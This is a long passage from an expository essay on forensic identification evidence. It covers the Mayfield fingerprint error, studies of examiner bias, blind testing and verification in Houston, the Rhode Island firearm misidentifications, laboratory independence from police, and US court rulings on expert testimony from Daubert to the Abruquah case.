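Nothing on Daoud's finger corresponded to the other five points. Green had not marked any of them before he saw Mayfield's print, and the Inspector General concluded that the print from the bag showed little or no sign of them. Green also changed his reading of five of the seven features he had marked for the computer, each time to fit Mayfield's print better. His original reading had been right in four of those five cases.

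The Inspector General called it circular reasoning when an examiner lets the known print shape what he sees in the smudged one. After noticing several real similarities, the examiner starts to expect more. He sees a clear feature in the known print, looks at the same place in the smudged one, and takes a blur for the same feature. He then counts the blur as further agreement.

The examiners also relied on details as small as pores, none of which corresponded to anything on Daoud's finger. Wieners had found one pair of tiny dots "very persuasive". The dots appeared in a print that the Army took by rolling Mayfield's finger, but not in a flat print from the same day or in the prints from his 1985 arrest.

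The examiners were more forgiving of differences. Under the FBI's rule, a single difference without a valid explanation should have prevented an identification. The examiners attributed the whole upper left of the print to a separate touch, perhaps by another person, even though the ridges seemed to continue across the gap and the pressure looked the same on both sides. Their explanations for other differences were individually plausible, but they relied on too many such explanations.

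In *Assessment of the FBI Laboratory's Responses to the Fingerprint Misidentification*, the Inspector General found that the examiners had not violated any specific provision of the relevant standards. Those standards ran to 11 pages and did not mention reasoning backward from the known print, so an examiner who followed them fully could have made the same mistake. The *Los Angeles Times*, in *Report Says Mistaken Arrest Was Due to FBI's Sloppy Work* (2006), described the FBI as sloppy and arrogant. The arrogance is hard to deny, but "sloppy" suggests that the examiners had ignored their instructions.

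### The verifier and the question of religion

It is less clear whether weak verification contributed. In June 2004, the FBI brought in seven outside fingerprint experts, and several concluded that knowledge of Green's result had "tainted" the later examinations. Wieners admitted that this knowledge had biased his own review. He also said that since becoming a unit chief in 2001 he had never had to resolve a disagreement between an examiner and a verifier, although his unit had made thousands of identifications.

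The Inspector General nevertheless found too little evidence to blame the verification procedure. Massey had declined an interview and left no notes on his reasoning, and colleagues said he would not have let another examiner's conclusion sway him. Moses had made the same mistake without any pressure to agree with an FBI colleague.

Moses's agreement is weaker evidence than the Inspector General suggests. In a later presentation, Moses described the point at which his mind "shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification", so he evidently knew what the FBI had concluded. A person under no pressure can still expect the FBI to be right. Nobody knows whether a verifier who had not heard Green's answer would have caught the error.

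Mayfield's lawsuit alleged that his religion had influenced the fingerprint examination. The Inspector General concluded that his religion could not have affected the original identification because the laboratory did not know about it. The records available to Green, Massey and Wieners included Mayfield's name and arrest and showed that the military had taken his fingerprints.

By the time the Spanish objected in April, the examiners had heard about Mayfield's religion, his terrorist client and his contacts with suspected terrorists. One examiner conceded that if the person identified had been someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless character from American advertising, the laboratory might have been more sceptical and caught its mistake. The Inspector General believed that these facts, including Mayfield's religion, had probably contributed to the laboratory's failure to reconsider,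 but that the similarity of the prints and the laboratory's faith in its own examiners mattered more.

Some of the outside experts also blamed the pressure of a terrorism case. The Inspector General found no evidence for this and noted that Green had searched for at least seven other prints from the same investigation without declaring a match.

The original error came mainly from the known print, and contextual bias in the usual sense probably entered only later, when the laboratory defended its identification.

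### Five examiners and their own old matches

A single case cannot show that case information changes examiners' conclusions, because nobody can repeat the original examination without that information. Itiel Dror, a cognitive neuroscientist, proposed an experiment to David Charlton, who supervised a British police fingerprint laboratory. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias and the Big Fingerprint Dust-Up*, Charlton was certain that examiners would stand by their decisions and urged Dror not to waste his time.

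*Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications* (Dror, Charlton and Péron, 2006) describes an experiment on five fingerprint experts with an average of 17 years' experience. Each had agreed months earlier to be tested at an unspecified time in the following year. For each expert, the researchers secretly took from the archives a pair of prints that the expert had declared a match in a real case in 2000. Two other experienced examiners, who knew nothing about the study, confirmed that all five pairs were matches.

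A colleague gave each expert the old pair of prints and said it was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched in the Madrid case. The experts could take as long as they wanted and use their normal equipment. They were told to ignore the background and judge only the prints. The researchers had picked experts who did not know what Mayfield's fingerprint looked like.

Only one expert declared a match again. Three said the prints definitely did not match, and one said there was not enough information to decide.

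Some of these changes might have happened anyway. The researchers did not give the experts a second pair without the Madrid story, so the study has no direct measure of how often they would have changed their minds for no particular reason. Kassin, Dror and Kukucka (2013) cite a study in which fingerprint examiners sometimes reached a different conclusion when they saw the same prints again. But ordinary inconsistency would have to be very common to explain the result. Suppose an examiner has a 30 percent chance of changing a decision with no prompting. The chance that at least four out of five would do so is:

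5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ = 0.03

The Madrid story probably changed some of the answers, but the share of examiners it would sway in general is much less certain. Four of the five examiners changed their answers, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval for that share of about 28 percent to more than 99 percent. Dror and colleagues argued that even if they had tested ten times as many people and nobody else had changed, about 10 percent of examiners would still have proved susceptible (the exact figure is 4 out of 50, or 8 percent). That is a fair defence of the claim that such examiners exist, provided that the story caused the changes.

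The story also gave the experts a better reason to doubt the match than examiners have in most cases, because the FBI had publicly withdrawn it. Since the story pushed them away from a match, the experiment produced no false matches, which are the errors that most threaten innocent defendants. Bias can presumably push examiners toward a match as well, but this experiment didn't test that.

Dror and Charlton soon followed with a larger test that used more ordinary information, such as a suspect's confession or the fact that he had been in custody at the time of the crime. They gave six experienced examiners eight pairs of prints each, all from the examiners' own past cases. Half were old matches and half were old exclusions, and some came with no biasing information, as a control. Four of the six examiners contradicted at least one of their earlier decisions. The design is better, but six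 examiners is still a very small sample.

In 2019, Glinda Cooper and Vanessa Meterko published a systematic review, *Cognitive bias research in forensic science*, which identified 29 studies, 11 of them on fingerprints. They found evidence of bias among practitioners and trainees in 9 of the 11 studies that supplied information about the suspect or the crime, and in all four that revealed an earlier decision. In a 2010 study, however, Kerstholt and colleagues gave Dutch firearm examiners suggestive information about bullets and found no influence on their conclusions. A count of positive studies gives little information about the size of the effect, and journals may be less likely to publish a study that finds nothing.

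### Difficult prints and ordinary casework

Defenders of fingerprint comparison can argue that context matters only when the prints are borderline, and Dror and colleagues largely agree. In their earlier experiments, an emotional story made university students more likely to see a match in unclear prints, but had little effect when the prints clearly matched or clearly differed. The researchers expect context to affect examiners mainly in difficult cases, such as distorted or partial prints from crime scenes.

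This limits how far the experiments generalize, but it is not very reassuring, because an examiner's opinion is most valuable when the prints are too unclear for anyone else to compare. Contextual information can also influence the examiner most on those prints.

The experiments show that case information can change experts' judgments, but not how often it leads to a wrong answer in casework. Estimating that would require knowing how many cases involve unclear prints, how often examiners hear information that suggests an answer, and how often that answer is wrong. If detectives usually have the right suspect, an examiner who leans toward their theory will often be correct. The share of experts who changed their minds in the Madrid experiment, 80 percent, is therefore not an error rate and cannot be compared with the false positive rates from black-box studies.

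A biased match can be a problem even when it is correct. If a confession persuades an examiner to declare a match from a doubtful print, the jury will count the confession twice, once when a detective describes it and again through the fingerprint evidence. If the confession was false, the match will seem to confirm it.

### Deciding what an examiner should know

The simplest remedy is to withhold information that the comparison does not require. A laboratory can appoint a case manager who reads the police file and passes on only what the examiner needs. With sequential unmasking, the examiner receives information in stages and records a judgment at each stage before seeing more.

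Practitioners rightly object that examiners need some context. A fingerprint on a wrinkled bag distorts differently from one on glass, and the chemicals used to reveal a print affect its appearance. For this reason, Wieners asked the Spanish police in March 2004 what surface the print was on and how it had been processed. Their answer, which might have helped the examiners, reached the FBI's counterterrorism division but apparently had not reached the laboratory by mid-April. By then, the examiners had learned about Mayfield's religion, which could not help them compare the prints.

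Two FBI unit chiefs claimed that access to the bag itself would have prevented the error. They said the position of the prints would have shown that one person left several of them in a single grasp, and that the disputed print came from a right middle finger, not from Mayfield's left index finger. The Inspector General was not persuaded. The prints were some distance apart on a flattened bag, and the Spanish police had concluded that they came from a single grasp only when they compared two of them with Daoud's fingers. The FBI had also not considered the bag necessary when it declared the match.

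Withholding case information would not have prevented Green's original mistake, because he made it before he knew Mayfield's name, but it might have helped in April. The Inspector General thought the laboratory should have found out why the Spanish police objected and given the prints to a new examiner who had not committed to an answer. Ideally, that examiner would also have known nothing about Mayfield's clients or his mosque.

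### Recording the questioned print first

To prevent circular reasoning, an examiner can record the features of the questioned print before looking at any known print. If Green had done this in full, the five imaginary points would have stood out as late additions, and he would have had to explain changing five of his original seven. He told the Inspector General that he routinely ignored his earlier markings when he began a comparison.

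A rule that examiners analyze the questioned print first can still let them revise that analysis later, because a clear known print can sometimes help them recognize a real feature in an unclear one. The Inspector General recommended giving less weight to features that the examiner notices only after seeing the known print. *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011), the office's follow-up, reports that the FBI now requires examiners to complete and document their analysis of a questioned print before viewing any known prints. Some other laboratories did not require this order.

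The Inspector General thought that such a record would probably have prevented the Mayfield error. Green's own markings support that view, but a single case cannot show how many other errors the rule prevents. Following the rule also takes time. Most database searches do not lead to an identification, so much of the paperwork could go unused, and the Inspector General warned that fuller documentation would require more staff or fewer cases.

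### Blind verification

In blind verification, the second examiner does not know what the first concluded. The FBI's outside experts recommended it after the Mayfield error, and the bureau had written procedures for it by 2011.

If a laboratory sends only identifications for verification, the second examiner can guess what the first one decided, even if that decision is deleted from the file. The laboratory therefore has to send some exclusions and inconclusive results too. The second examiner also needs a copy of the print without the first examiner's markings.

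In the large bullet study by NIST and Noblis, no second examiner repeated another's false match, which is encouraging, though few examiners saw each problem. The Mayfield case is a reason not to expect too much from a second examiner. If one examiner makes a false match in 600 comparisons, roughly the rate in the FBI's fingerprint test, two independent examiners would both be wrong only once in 360,000, provided that all pairs of prints are equally difficult.

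Suppose instead that one pair in 300 is so deceptive that half of all examiners would call it a match, and that nobody makes a mistake on the others. One examiner would still be wrong once in 600 comparisons, but two would both be wrong once in 1,200, so a blind check would catch only half of the false matches. Mayfield's print was deceptive in this way, and four examiners wrongly called it a match.

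## Blind tests in working laboratories and control by police

Accredited crime laboratories must give their examiners regular proficiency tests, and examiners often cite their scores in court. In most of these tests, a company sends out items with known answers, and the examiners know that they are being tested. Few laboratories run blind tests, in which someone places the test item in ordinary casework so that the examiner takes it for real evidence.

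### What open proficiency tests leave out

Laboratories use proficiency tests mainly to find staff whose work falls below a minimum standard, and an easy test is enough for that. In *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, Scurich and Albright (2026) compare such a test to a calibration check on an instrument. An instrument that fails the check can't be trusted, but one that passes may still give wrong readings in the field. The error rate on firearm tests from Collaborative Testing Services (CTS), the main American supplier, is usually 1 percent or less.

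The 2023 CTS test that the Texas commission used as an illustration was much harder. In that test, 19 percent of the answers about three bullets from the wrong gun were false matches, or 37 percent with inconclusive answers left out.

These figures are no better a guide to casework than the usual 1 percent. AFTE asked some participants what had gone wrong. Some had assumed that at least one bullet must match. One believed that his laboratory no longer allowed inconclusive answers, so he gave the definite answer he leaned toward. The test kits also differed. Of two that a member of AFTE's committee bought, only one had bullets marked well enough for a definite conclusion. CTS accepted both "elimination" and "inconclusive" as correct, so an examiner could pass without eliminating any of the three bullets.

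Researchers can't easily hide a test from the people taking it. Monson and colleagues explain that the law on research with human subjects required them to tell examiners about their study. They also say there is no evidence that volunteers perform better than other examiners. But a laboratory checking its own work can tell staff that tests will come without saying when.

### How Houston hides a test

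The Houston Forensic Science Center began work in 2014 as a public corporation independent of the police, although the police still send it most of its cases. In 2015 it started slipping mock cases in among the real ones. The programme covers six forensic disciplines, according to *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing*.

Neuman, Hundl and colleagues (2022), in *Blind testing in firearms*, describe how the center prepares a firearm case:

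1. Staff in the quality division, which is separate from the sections that examine evidence, invent a case of a kind that Houston's police often submit.
2. They fire bullets and cartridge cases from guns that the police plan to destroy, guns that employees own, or guns in the laboratory's reference collection. If they use more than one gun, they usually mark the items with ink that shows only under ultraviolet light, so that they can tell them apart later.
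3. They package and submit the items as the police would. Real cartridge cases go into a national ballistic database first, so the staff have to imitate that step without putting mock evidence into the database.
4. One examiner makes the comparison and a second verifies it, as in any other case.
5. The quality division or the firearms manager checks the agreed result against the correct answer.

Since 2018 the aim has been one mock firearm case a month, about 5 percent of the section's output. Managers also act as intermediaries between the police and the examiners to keep out irrelevant case information, according to Forensic Resources' *The Blind Leading the Blind*.

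The examiners know that mock cases exist. An examiner who spots one wins a gift card. The laboratory's director, Peter Stout, told Undark for *Rifling Through the Evidence* that an examiner who mistakes a real case for a test owes him a dollar. One examiner recognized a test because the gun smelled too old for the supposed crime.

### No false matches in 51 cases

Between December 2015 and June 2021, 11 examiners completed 51 mock cases. Neuman and colleagues' totals give these results for items that the examiners compared:

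| Items | True source | Correct | Inconclusive | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartridge cases | Same gun | 184 | 10 | 0 | 194 |
| Cartridge cases | Different guns | 24 | 47 | 0 | 71 |
| Bullets | Same gun | 83 | 109 | 0 | 192 |
| Bullets | Different guns | 13 | 59 | 0 | 72 |

A record without errors is encouraging, but the examiners reached a definite conclusion in only 37 comparisons of items from different guns. By PCAST's formula, 37 correct answers out of 37 are consistent with a false positive rate as high as 7.8 percent. The real uncertainty is larger, because the same bullet often appeared in several comparisons. All 13 bullet eliminations were based on class characteristics, so no examiner ruled out a gun from the fine marks on a bullet.

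The examiners called 74 percent of the different-gun comparisons inconclusive, against 31 percent of the same-gun ones. For bullets, the rates were 82 and 57 percent, so close that an inconclusive answer was almost useless as evidence either way. Neuman and colleagues warn against treating these as casework rates, since the laboratory deliberately chose difficult items. Nobody could establish the right answer for 12 further bullet comparisons, all reported as inconclusive, because staff had not marked the bullets or the ink had rubbed off.

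These results come from pairs of examiners, so they don't show how often one examiner working alone would be wrong. After the laboratory introduced a formal policy on disagreements in 2018, it recorded only one difference of opinion in the mock cases. The first examiner called a comparison of two distorted bullets inconclusive, and the second declared a match. They discussed it and settled on "inconclusive", although the same gun had fired both bullets.

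In most Houston cases the second examiner can see the first one's conclusion, but the center also runs some blind verifications. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* reports that the two examiners initially disagreed in eight of the first 40 blind verifications. These cases may have differed from the others in other ways, but Scurich and Albright report that in a European study of real casework, the odds of disagreement were five times higher when the second examiner did not know the first one's answer. The researchers in the European study did not know the true sources, so they could not tell which examiner was right.

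### When examiners recognize a test

In 2025 the psychologist Nicholas Scurich, working with Stout and other Houston staff, published an analysis of what happened when examiners recognized blind tests. Three of the 11 examiners had identified mock samples. Undark reports that examiners who recognized a test were 43.5 percent more likely to answer "inconclusive". Taken literally, that would raise an inconclusive rate of 40 percent to about 57 percent.

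That would support Dorfman and Valliant's worry that inconclusive answers hide errors in studies where examiners know they are being tested. Scurich called the Houston data "direct proof" that examiners change their behaviour. Itiel Dror wrote that the data refuted "the entire enterprise of the black-box studies".

Three examiners are too few to support that conclusion, and they were not randomly assigned to recognize a test. They may already have been more cautious than their colleagues, and the samples they recognized as tests may have been harder to compare. For example, an old gun with a suspicious smell may also leave poor marks. Stout cautioned that the test was designed for quality control and that the results might not apply to the roughly 900 examiners he estimates work in the United States. Max Guyll, who led the study of 228 examiners, said that several problems prevented firm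 conclusions. The journal's editor told Undark that it had opened an investigation after receiving concerns about the paper.

Houston's figures suggest that awareness of a test only partly explains why examiners call more comparisons inconclusive in studies than in casework. Its examiners called 66 percent of the different-gun cartridge-case comparisons inconclusive in tests meant to be blind, compared with 51 percent in the second Ames study, where everyone knew about the test. Houston's harder items and local habits could account for its higher rate, but item difficulty and laboratory habits could equally account for much of the difference between studies and ordinary casework. Examiners in a survey by Scurich and colleagues said that they called about 20 percent of their cases inconclusive, but that figure is uncertain too because they were volunteers describing their own work.

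The analysis gives a good reason to run more blind tests. To find out whether examiners perform differently when they know they are being tested, researchers could give them matched items as declared tests and as apparent casework, in random order.

### Why few laboratories copy Houston

Laboratories often cite cost as an obstacle to blind testing. Houston spent a lot on supplies at the start, but it reported in 2019 that, outside toxicology, preparing the samples costs little each year compared with buying open proficiency tests. That comparison covers supplies but not the time spent inventing cases, firing guns and keeping track of the answers.

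Blind testing is harder for a small laboratory. Houston's laboratory has a quality division whose staff do not examine evidence, and enough casework to conceal one extra case a month. In a unit with three examiners, the person who prepares the test may sit next to the person who takes it. A small laboratory also needs cooperation from the police and guns that its examiners won't recognize from its own collection.

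Realistic test evidence is hard to make, even with money. Stout said that his quality staff were still trying to make bullets that looked as if they had passed through a person and hit a wall, because a bullet fired into a laboratory tank comes out too clean.

Laboratories could share the work by preparing mock cases for one another. This would let small units take part and make examiners less likely to recognize a colleague's gun. A manager may still hesitate, because if a blind test exposes a false match, defence lawyers could cite it in every case the examiner has handled. That risk does not justify avoiding blind tests, but it may be an important reason why managers avoid them.

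### Four wrong opinions in Rhode Island

The Rhode Island State Crime Laboratory had only three firearm examiners, and all three wrongly linked 13 cartridge cases from a Pawtucket murder case to the same Glock pistol. The laboratory hired Ronald Nichols, a firearm examiner who had defended AFTE's theory against its critics, to find out what had happened. *Report of Findings* (Nichols, 2024) identifies the examiners only by number.

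Examiner 2 made the original match in 2021, and Examiner 3 verified it. In April 2022 a national centre that searches the ballistic database linked the same cartridge cases to a different Glock. Such leads go to police investigators, who decide whether to ask the laboratory to confirm them. They apparently did not pursue this one, probably because the laboratory had already matched the cartridge cases to a gun.

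By 2024 Examiner 2 could not testify, so Examiner 3, who had verified the evidence three years earlier, re-examined it and again declared a match. Examiner 1 verified that result after hearing from Examiner 2 in conversation that the case was an identification. Rhode Island PBS's *What Will It Take to Exonerate the Rhode Island State Crime Lab?* reported that the error was discovered when an examination correctly linked the cartridge cases to the other Glock, which the Boston police had.

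Nichols did not think the comparison was difficult. The examiners had relied on a mark made where the cartridge case scrapes the edge of the firing-pin hole, and he found only incidental agreement there. The breech-face marks were different enough to amount to a difference in class characteristics. The firing-pin dents were clearly different too.

Four independent examinations, each with a false positive rate of 1 in 50, would all be wrong about once in six million cases. Nichols's account rules out a pair of misleadingly similar prints like those in the Mayfield case, so the examiners' shared expectation of a match explains the errors much better than chance does.

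Nichols blamed a lack of diligence, probably made worse by confirmation bias, and said that the laboratory's written procedures had not caused the error. He placed too little blame on the procedures. The laboratory told him that its verifications were blind, but the first examiner's result and the verifier's seem to have been recorded on the same worksheet. The laboratory also let Examiner 3 re-examine a case after he had committed himself to an answer. A critique in Scientific American placed more of the blame on this kind of verification, and its argument fits the sequence of events better.

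The laboratory had the usual signs of quality: accreditation, procedures standard for the field, and more proficiency testing than the minimum. Examiner 2 had earlier made a false identification in a proficiency test because, he said, he was convinced there had to be at least one match. He then passed a special competency test with ten consecutively made barrels, but the instructions showed it was a closed-set test, so choosing the closest fit was enough. Nichols recommended removing him from comparison work despite the perfect score.

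Nichols re-examined 14 other cases and found no more false matches. The laboratory had chosen those cases itself, and not all of them involved identifications, so his result is weak evidence of how many other errors there might be. He strongly recommended further re-examinations.

In August 2024, the commission that oversees the Rhode Island State Crime Laboratory recommended suspending firearm comparisons and sending evidence to an outside laboratory, according to the state's Attorney General. All three examiners later left. Rhode Island PBS's *Rhode Island State Crime Lab Passes Accreditation Review* reported that the laboratory then passed an accreditation review while still trying to fill their posts. Accreditors afterwards found that it had stopped requiring technical review of its ballistic-database reports, a requirement it restored in March 2026, according to the *Rhode Island State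 Crime Laboratory Resolved Nonconformity Assessment Report* (2026). Accreditors can notice a missing review by reading the files, but someone has to compare the cartridge cases again to notice a wrong match.

### The case for taking laboratories away from the police

Rhode Island's crime laboratory is on a university campus, but the state's chief prosecutor, the attorney general, chairs the commission that oversees it. Many other American crime laboratories belong directly to a police department or a prosecutor's office.

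In its 2009 report, the National Research Council's committee recommended that Congress give states and cities money to remove all public forensic laboratories from the administrative control of police and prosecutors. Congress never created the national forensic institute that would have distributed the funds.

The committee argued that science is best done in a scientific setting. An examiner in a police department may feel pressure to work less carefully so that detectives get a quick answer. The laboratory also competes with the rest of the department for money, and a police chief may prefer to hire more officers than to fund a validation study. If the laboratory had a separate budget, its director could set its priorities.

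Some laboratories have had a more direct financial interest in convictions. In a 2013 article on incentives for false convictions, Roger Koppl and Meghan Sacks described state laws that make defendants pay laboratory fees only if they are convicted. North Carolina, for example, set a fee of $600 to support its state laboratory. The money goes to the laboratory, not the examiner, and the incentive doesn't prove that anyone changed a result. Such fees are still an indefensible way to fund a laboratory, and legislators could abolish them without moving examiners out of police buildings.

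The best evidence that working for one side can affect an expert's judgment comes from psychology. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess offenders from the same case files. They led some of the experts to believe that the prosecution had hired them and others that the defence had. The experts scored the offenders on two standard scales for the risk of reoffending.

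Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence. The difference was larger on the psychopathy checklist, which requires more judgment, than on a scale based mostly on facts such as age and previous convictions. Because the researchers assigned the sides at random, lawyers' habit of hiring sympathetic experts can't explain the result.

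The experts assigned risk scores, so the experiment did not test whether firearm examiners see more similarity between two bullets when the police employ them. A risk score can shift by a few points, while a firearm examiner chooses among a few categories. But firearm comparison also depends on judgment, and the experts in the experiment had only a brief connection with their supposed employer. It would be surprising if years in a police department had no effect.

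The result also shows a limit of the 2009 recommendation. The experts responded to the side they thought they were helping, and moving an examiner to a different employer doesn't change who asks for the comparison. Houston's examiners don't report to a police chief, but most of their cases still come from the police.

### Washington and England

Washington, D.C., followed the committee's advice in 2012 when it opened a Department of Forensic Sciences separate from the city's police. Its first director, Max Houck, had co-written the FBI's study of hair comparisons. He resigned in 2015 after auditors criticized the laboratory's DNA work and the city suspended that work.

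The laboratory later had a worse failure in its firearms work. It had reported that one gun fired cartridge cases from two killings in 2015, but outside examiners working for prosecutors disagreed. Experts the prosecutors commissioned to review the laboratory accused its managers of altering conflicting results. In 2021 the body that also accredits Houston's laboratory suspended and then withdrew the city laboratory's accreditation. The city had to send evidence elsewhere, and by early 2024 its laboratory had regained accreditation for only part of its work, including DNA.

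Prosecutors helped to expose the problem, which counts against the view that distance from prosecutors is enough to keep a laboratory honest. Police laboratories have failed just as badly. Detroit closed its police laboratory in 2008 after an audit reported serious errors in about one in ten of the firearm cases it sampled. Gutierrez, in a law journal article, cites news coverage of that laboratory alongside a December 2021 outside assessment of the Washington laboratory.

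The government-owned Forensic Science Service did much of the laboratory work for police forces in England and Wales until the government closed it in March 2012. The service had been losing about £2 million a month. Private companies took over part of its work, and police forces did more forensic work in their own units.

The companies were legally independent of the police but relied on them for contracts. In 2017 the authorities disclosed that staff at one company, Randox Testing Services, might have manipulated drug-test data in more than 10,000 cases. Two years later, a House of Lords committee called the quality and delivery of forensic science in England and Wales inadequate.

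Parliament responded with the Forensic Science Regulator Act 2021, which gave the regulator legal powers to investigate and restrict unsafe work. A statutory code took effect in October 2023 and applies to police units as well as private companies. In November 2024 the home secretary announced a national policing centre whose shared services would include forensics, and a January 2026 white paper made the plan part of a proposed National Police Service. Centralising forensics could reduce differences between forces, but it would keep the work within policing, contrary to what the American committee wanted.

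### What separation costs and what it can achieve

A separate laboratory needs its own managers, buildings and computer systems, and someone must carry evidence back and forth. For a small town with two examiners, that could cost more than the forensic work. Several towns could share one laboratory, but the journeys would be longer and the waits might be too.

A case manager can give examiners the few facts that a comparison requires, whoever runs the laboratory. This addresses another objection from police officers, that examiners need to know about the case.

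The missed lead in Rhode Island is a better argument against distancing examiners from detectives. Investigators received information that could have exposed the false match, but it apparently never reached the laboratory in a form that prompted a fresh look. More distance could make such failures more common. However, Scurich and Albright warn that a database lead can bias an examiner by presenting a suspected match to confirm. A laboratory could have its quality staff receive all leads and, when one conflicts with an earlier result, send the evidence to an examiner who knows neither the result nor the suggested match.

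Independence from the police mainly protects people who might report bad news. A director who does not answer to a police chief can more easily refuse a detective's request for a quick result, spend money on blind tests and publish the failures. Houston's laboratory funded blind tests and published the failures after it became independent, though one laboratory is not enough evidence that independence was the cause. In Rhode Island, some discussion of the errors took place in private. DiLauro (2025), testifying to state legislators about reforming oversight of the laboratory, complained that the commission's private sessions had limited public access to information.

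Independence does not make examiners more accurate, and the Washington case shows that an independent manager can also have reasons to conceal a mistake. Blind tests and blind verification bear more directly on accuracy, and police laboratories could introduce both without reorganizing first. A police department that runs its own blind tests should have to publish the results, including the number of definite conclusions, because otherwise its chief could stop the programme after the first embarrassing error.

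## How judges have screened forensic experts, from Daubert to the 2023 amendment of Rule 702

American judges must decide whether expert testimony is reliable enough for jurors to hear, a duty called gatekeeping. They could have used it to demand error rates from forensic examiners long before PCAST did, but for decades very few tried.

### From general acceptance to reliability

For most of the twentieth century, judges relied on *Frye v. United States* (1923), the lie-detector ruling that the court in *People v. Marx* avoided applying. Under Frye, a scientific technique had to be generally accepted "in the particular field in which it belongs". This spares judges from evaluating science they may not understand, but someone still has to decide who belongs to the field. Firearm examiners accept firearm comparison almost unanimously, so if they are the field, the method passes without having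 been tested.

The Supreme Court replaced the Frye test for federal courts in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a civil case about whether a drug for morning sickness had caused birth defects. Judges now had to assess reliability themselves, and the court suggested five questions, known as the Daubert factors:

1. Can the method be tested, and has anyone tested it?
2. Have other scientists reviewed it, and has it been published?
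3. What is its known or potential error rate?
4. Do any standards control how people use it?
5. Is it generally accepted?

In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court said a judge may exclude an opinion when there is "too great an analytical gap" between the data and the conclusion. *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) concerned an engineer who had judged by sight and touch why a tyre burst. The Court extended gatekeeping to every kind of expert, so forensic examiners could no longer avoid scrutiny by calling their work a skill instead of a science.

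But *Kumho Tire* also let judges use some, all or none of the five questions, depending on the testimony. Some flexibility makes sense, because one rule has to cover chemists, economists and mechanics. But that flexibility also allowed a judge to skip the question about error rates when screening a firearm examiner.

*Daubert* bound only the federal courts, and most criminal trials take place in state courts, which follow their own rules of evidence. Maryland used a version of the *Frye* test until 2020, and New Jersey's criminal courts did until 2023.

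### Why criminal trials changed so little

Judges could easily rely on precedent when deciding whether to admit firearm testimony. Until the National Research Council's criticism, most courts seem to have accepted it without incident, according to Fader's majority opinion in the leading case on the subject, *Kobina Ebo Abruquah v. State of Maryland* (2023). In 2004 a federal judge in Maryland wrote that "numerous cases have confirmed the reliability" of the method. In 2007 a federal judge in Georgia let an examiner testify "to a 100% degree of certainty". Many judges in the earlier cases had asked only whether examiners accepted the method.

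Judges also trusted cross-examination. In *Daubert*, the Supreme Court called it one of the proper ways to attack "shaky but admissible evidence", a phrase judges often quote when they admit an expert. Good questions can expose weaknesses in an expert's evidence. When defence lawyers questioned the examiner Scott McVeigh before the trial in *Abruquah*, he admitted that he did not know how the manufacturer made the revolver or how many similar ones had reached the area. He would not say whether he had ever declared a match on as few as two features.

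Those lawyers had unusual help from two witnesses they called over five days of hearings, a metallurgist who had spent 24 years at the FBI Laboratory and a law school dean who specializes in scientific evidence. They still had no firearm examiner of their own. One of the dissenting judges held this against the defendant, but Fader replied that nothing in the record showed that any examiner had been available to him. Most criminal defendants cannot afford a challenge like this, though a company facing a large damages claim usually can.

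Appeals seldom correct the result, because an appeal court overturns a decision about expert testimony only if the trial judge abused their discretion. Maryland's judges have described such an abuse as a decision that "no reasonable person" would make. An appeal court may therefore uphold two trial judges who ruled in opposite ways on the same evidence. Judges have set very different limits on McVeigh's own testimony. In *United States v. Medley*, a federal judge in Maryland let him say only that the marks on some cartridges were consistent with a gun, while a state judge in *Abruquah* let him say that the defendant's gun had fired the bullets.

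Reopening an old conviction is harder still. Law360's *Decades After Bombing Conviction, Forensics Don't Hold Up* describes how a man named Genrich challenged the toolmark evidence against him in 2016, with support from a forensic scientist from the National Research Council's committee. The trial court refused to hold a hearing, reasoning that the new evidence merely impeached the prosecution's expert when it needed to have "neutralized" his testimony. Genrich had to appeal to get the hearing.

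### What judges did with the 2009 and 2016 reports

In 2017 and 2020, two federal appeals courts acknowledged the criticisms but still upheld testimony about matches. One court referred to the National Research Council's report and the other to PCAST's.

Other judges limited what the examiner could say. Stuckey (2025) reports in *Abruquah and the Uncertain Future of Forensic Feature-Comparison Evidence* that the legal scholar Brandon Garrett and colleagues found 37 cases between 2005 and 2022 in which judges limited firearm examiners' testimony, or about two a year nationwide. The count excludes cases in which judges admitted a match in full, many of them without a written opinion, so it cannot show what share of judges imposed limits. Fader described the stricter limits as still a minority position in 2023.

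The permitted wording has varied a great deal:

- The examiner may declare a match but may not say how certain it is (*Willock*, 2010).
- It is "more likely than not" that the items came from the same gun (*Glynn*, 2008).
- The marks are consistent with the gun (*Medley*).
- The gun cannot be excluded as the source (*Shipp*, 2019).
- Some areas of the marks are similar (*Briscoe*, 2023).
- The examiner may describe only class characteristics, such as the calibre and the shape of the firing pin (*Adams*, 2020).

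Several of these formulas are less careful than they sound. "More likely than not" requires a prior probability, which is not for the examiner to judge. "Cannot be excluded" could be said of every pistol of the same model if the examiner has compared only class characteristics. Forbidding words like "certain" may achieve little. The trial judge in *Abruquah* forbade them, but the examiner, McVeigh, still told the jury that each bullet had been fired from the revolver.

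In February 2023, an Illinois trial judge excluded firearm identification altogether in *People v. Winfield*. According to Stuckey, no court had done so before. In December 2024, the judge's successor vacated the ruling, found the evidence generally accepted, and barred only claims to "a reasonable degree of scientific certainty".

### The murder case that divided Maryland's judges

In August 2012, police found Ivan Aguirre-Herrera shot dead in his bedroom in Prince George's County, Maryland. He had been shot five times. His housemate, Kobina Abruquah, told the police that he kept a Glock pistol and a Taurus .38 revolver in the basement ceiling. Officers had been called to the house three times, probably on the night of the killing, because the two men were quarrelling. A former cellmate testified that Abruquah had confessed.

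McVeigh ruled out the Glock based on its class characteristics. He then compared test fires from the Taurus with four bullets and a fragment from the scene, and concluded that the Taurus had fired all five. A jury convicted Abruquah of murder. After Maryland adopted the Daubert standard, the trial judge reconsidered the testimony. He praised the defence's "Herculean effort" but thought the jury should still hear the evidence, because the defence's criticisms concerned how much weight to give it.

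On June 20, 2023, the Supreme Court of Maryland voted 4–3 to reverse the conviction and order a new trial. It held that an examiner may tell a jury whether the marks on a bullet are consistent with those from a known gun but, on the evidence in this record, may not say without qualification that the gun fired the bullet.

### The majority's reasons

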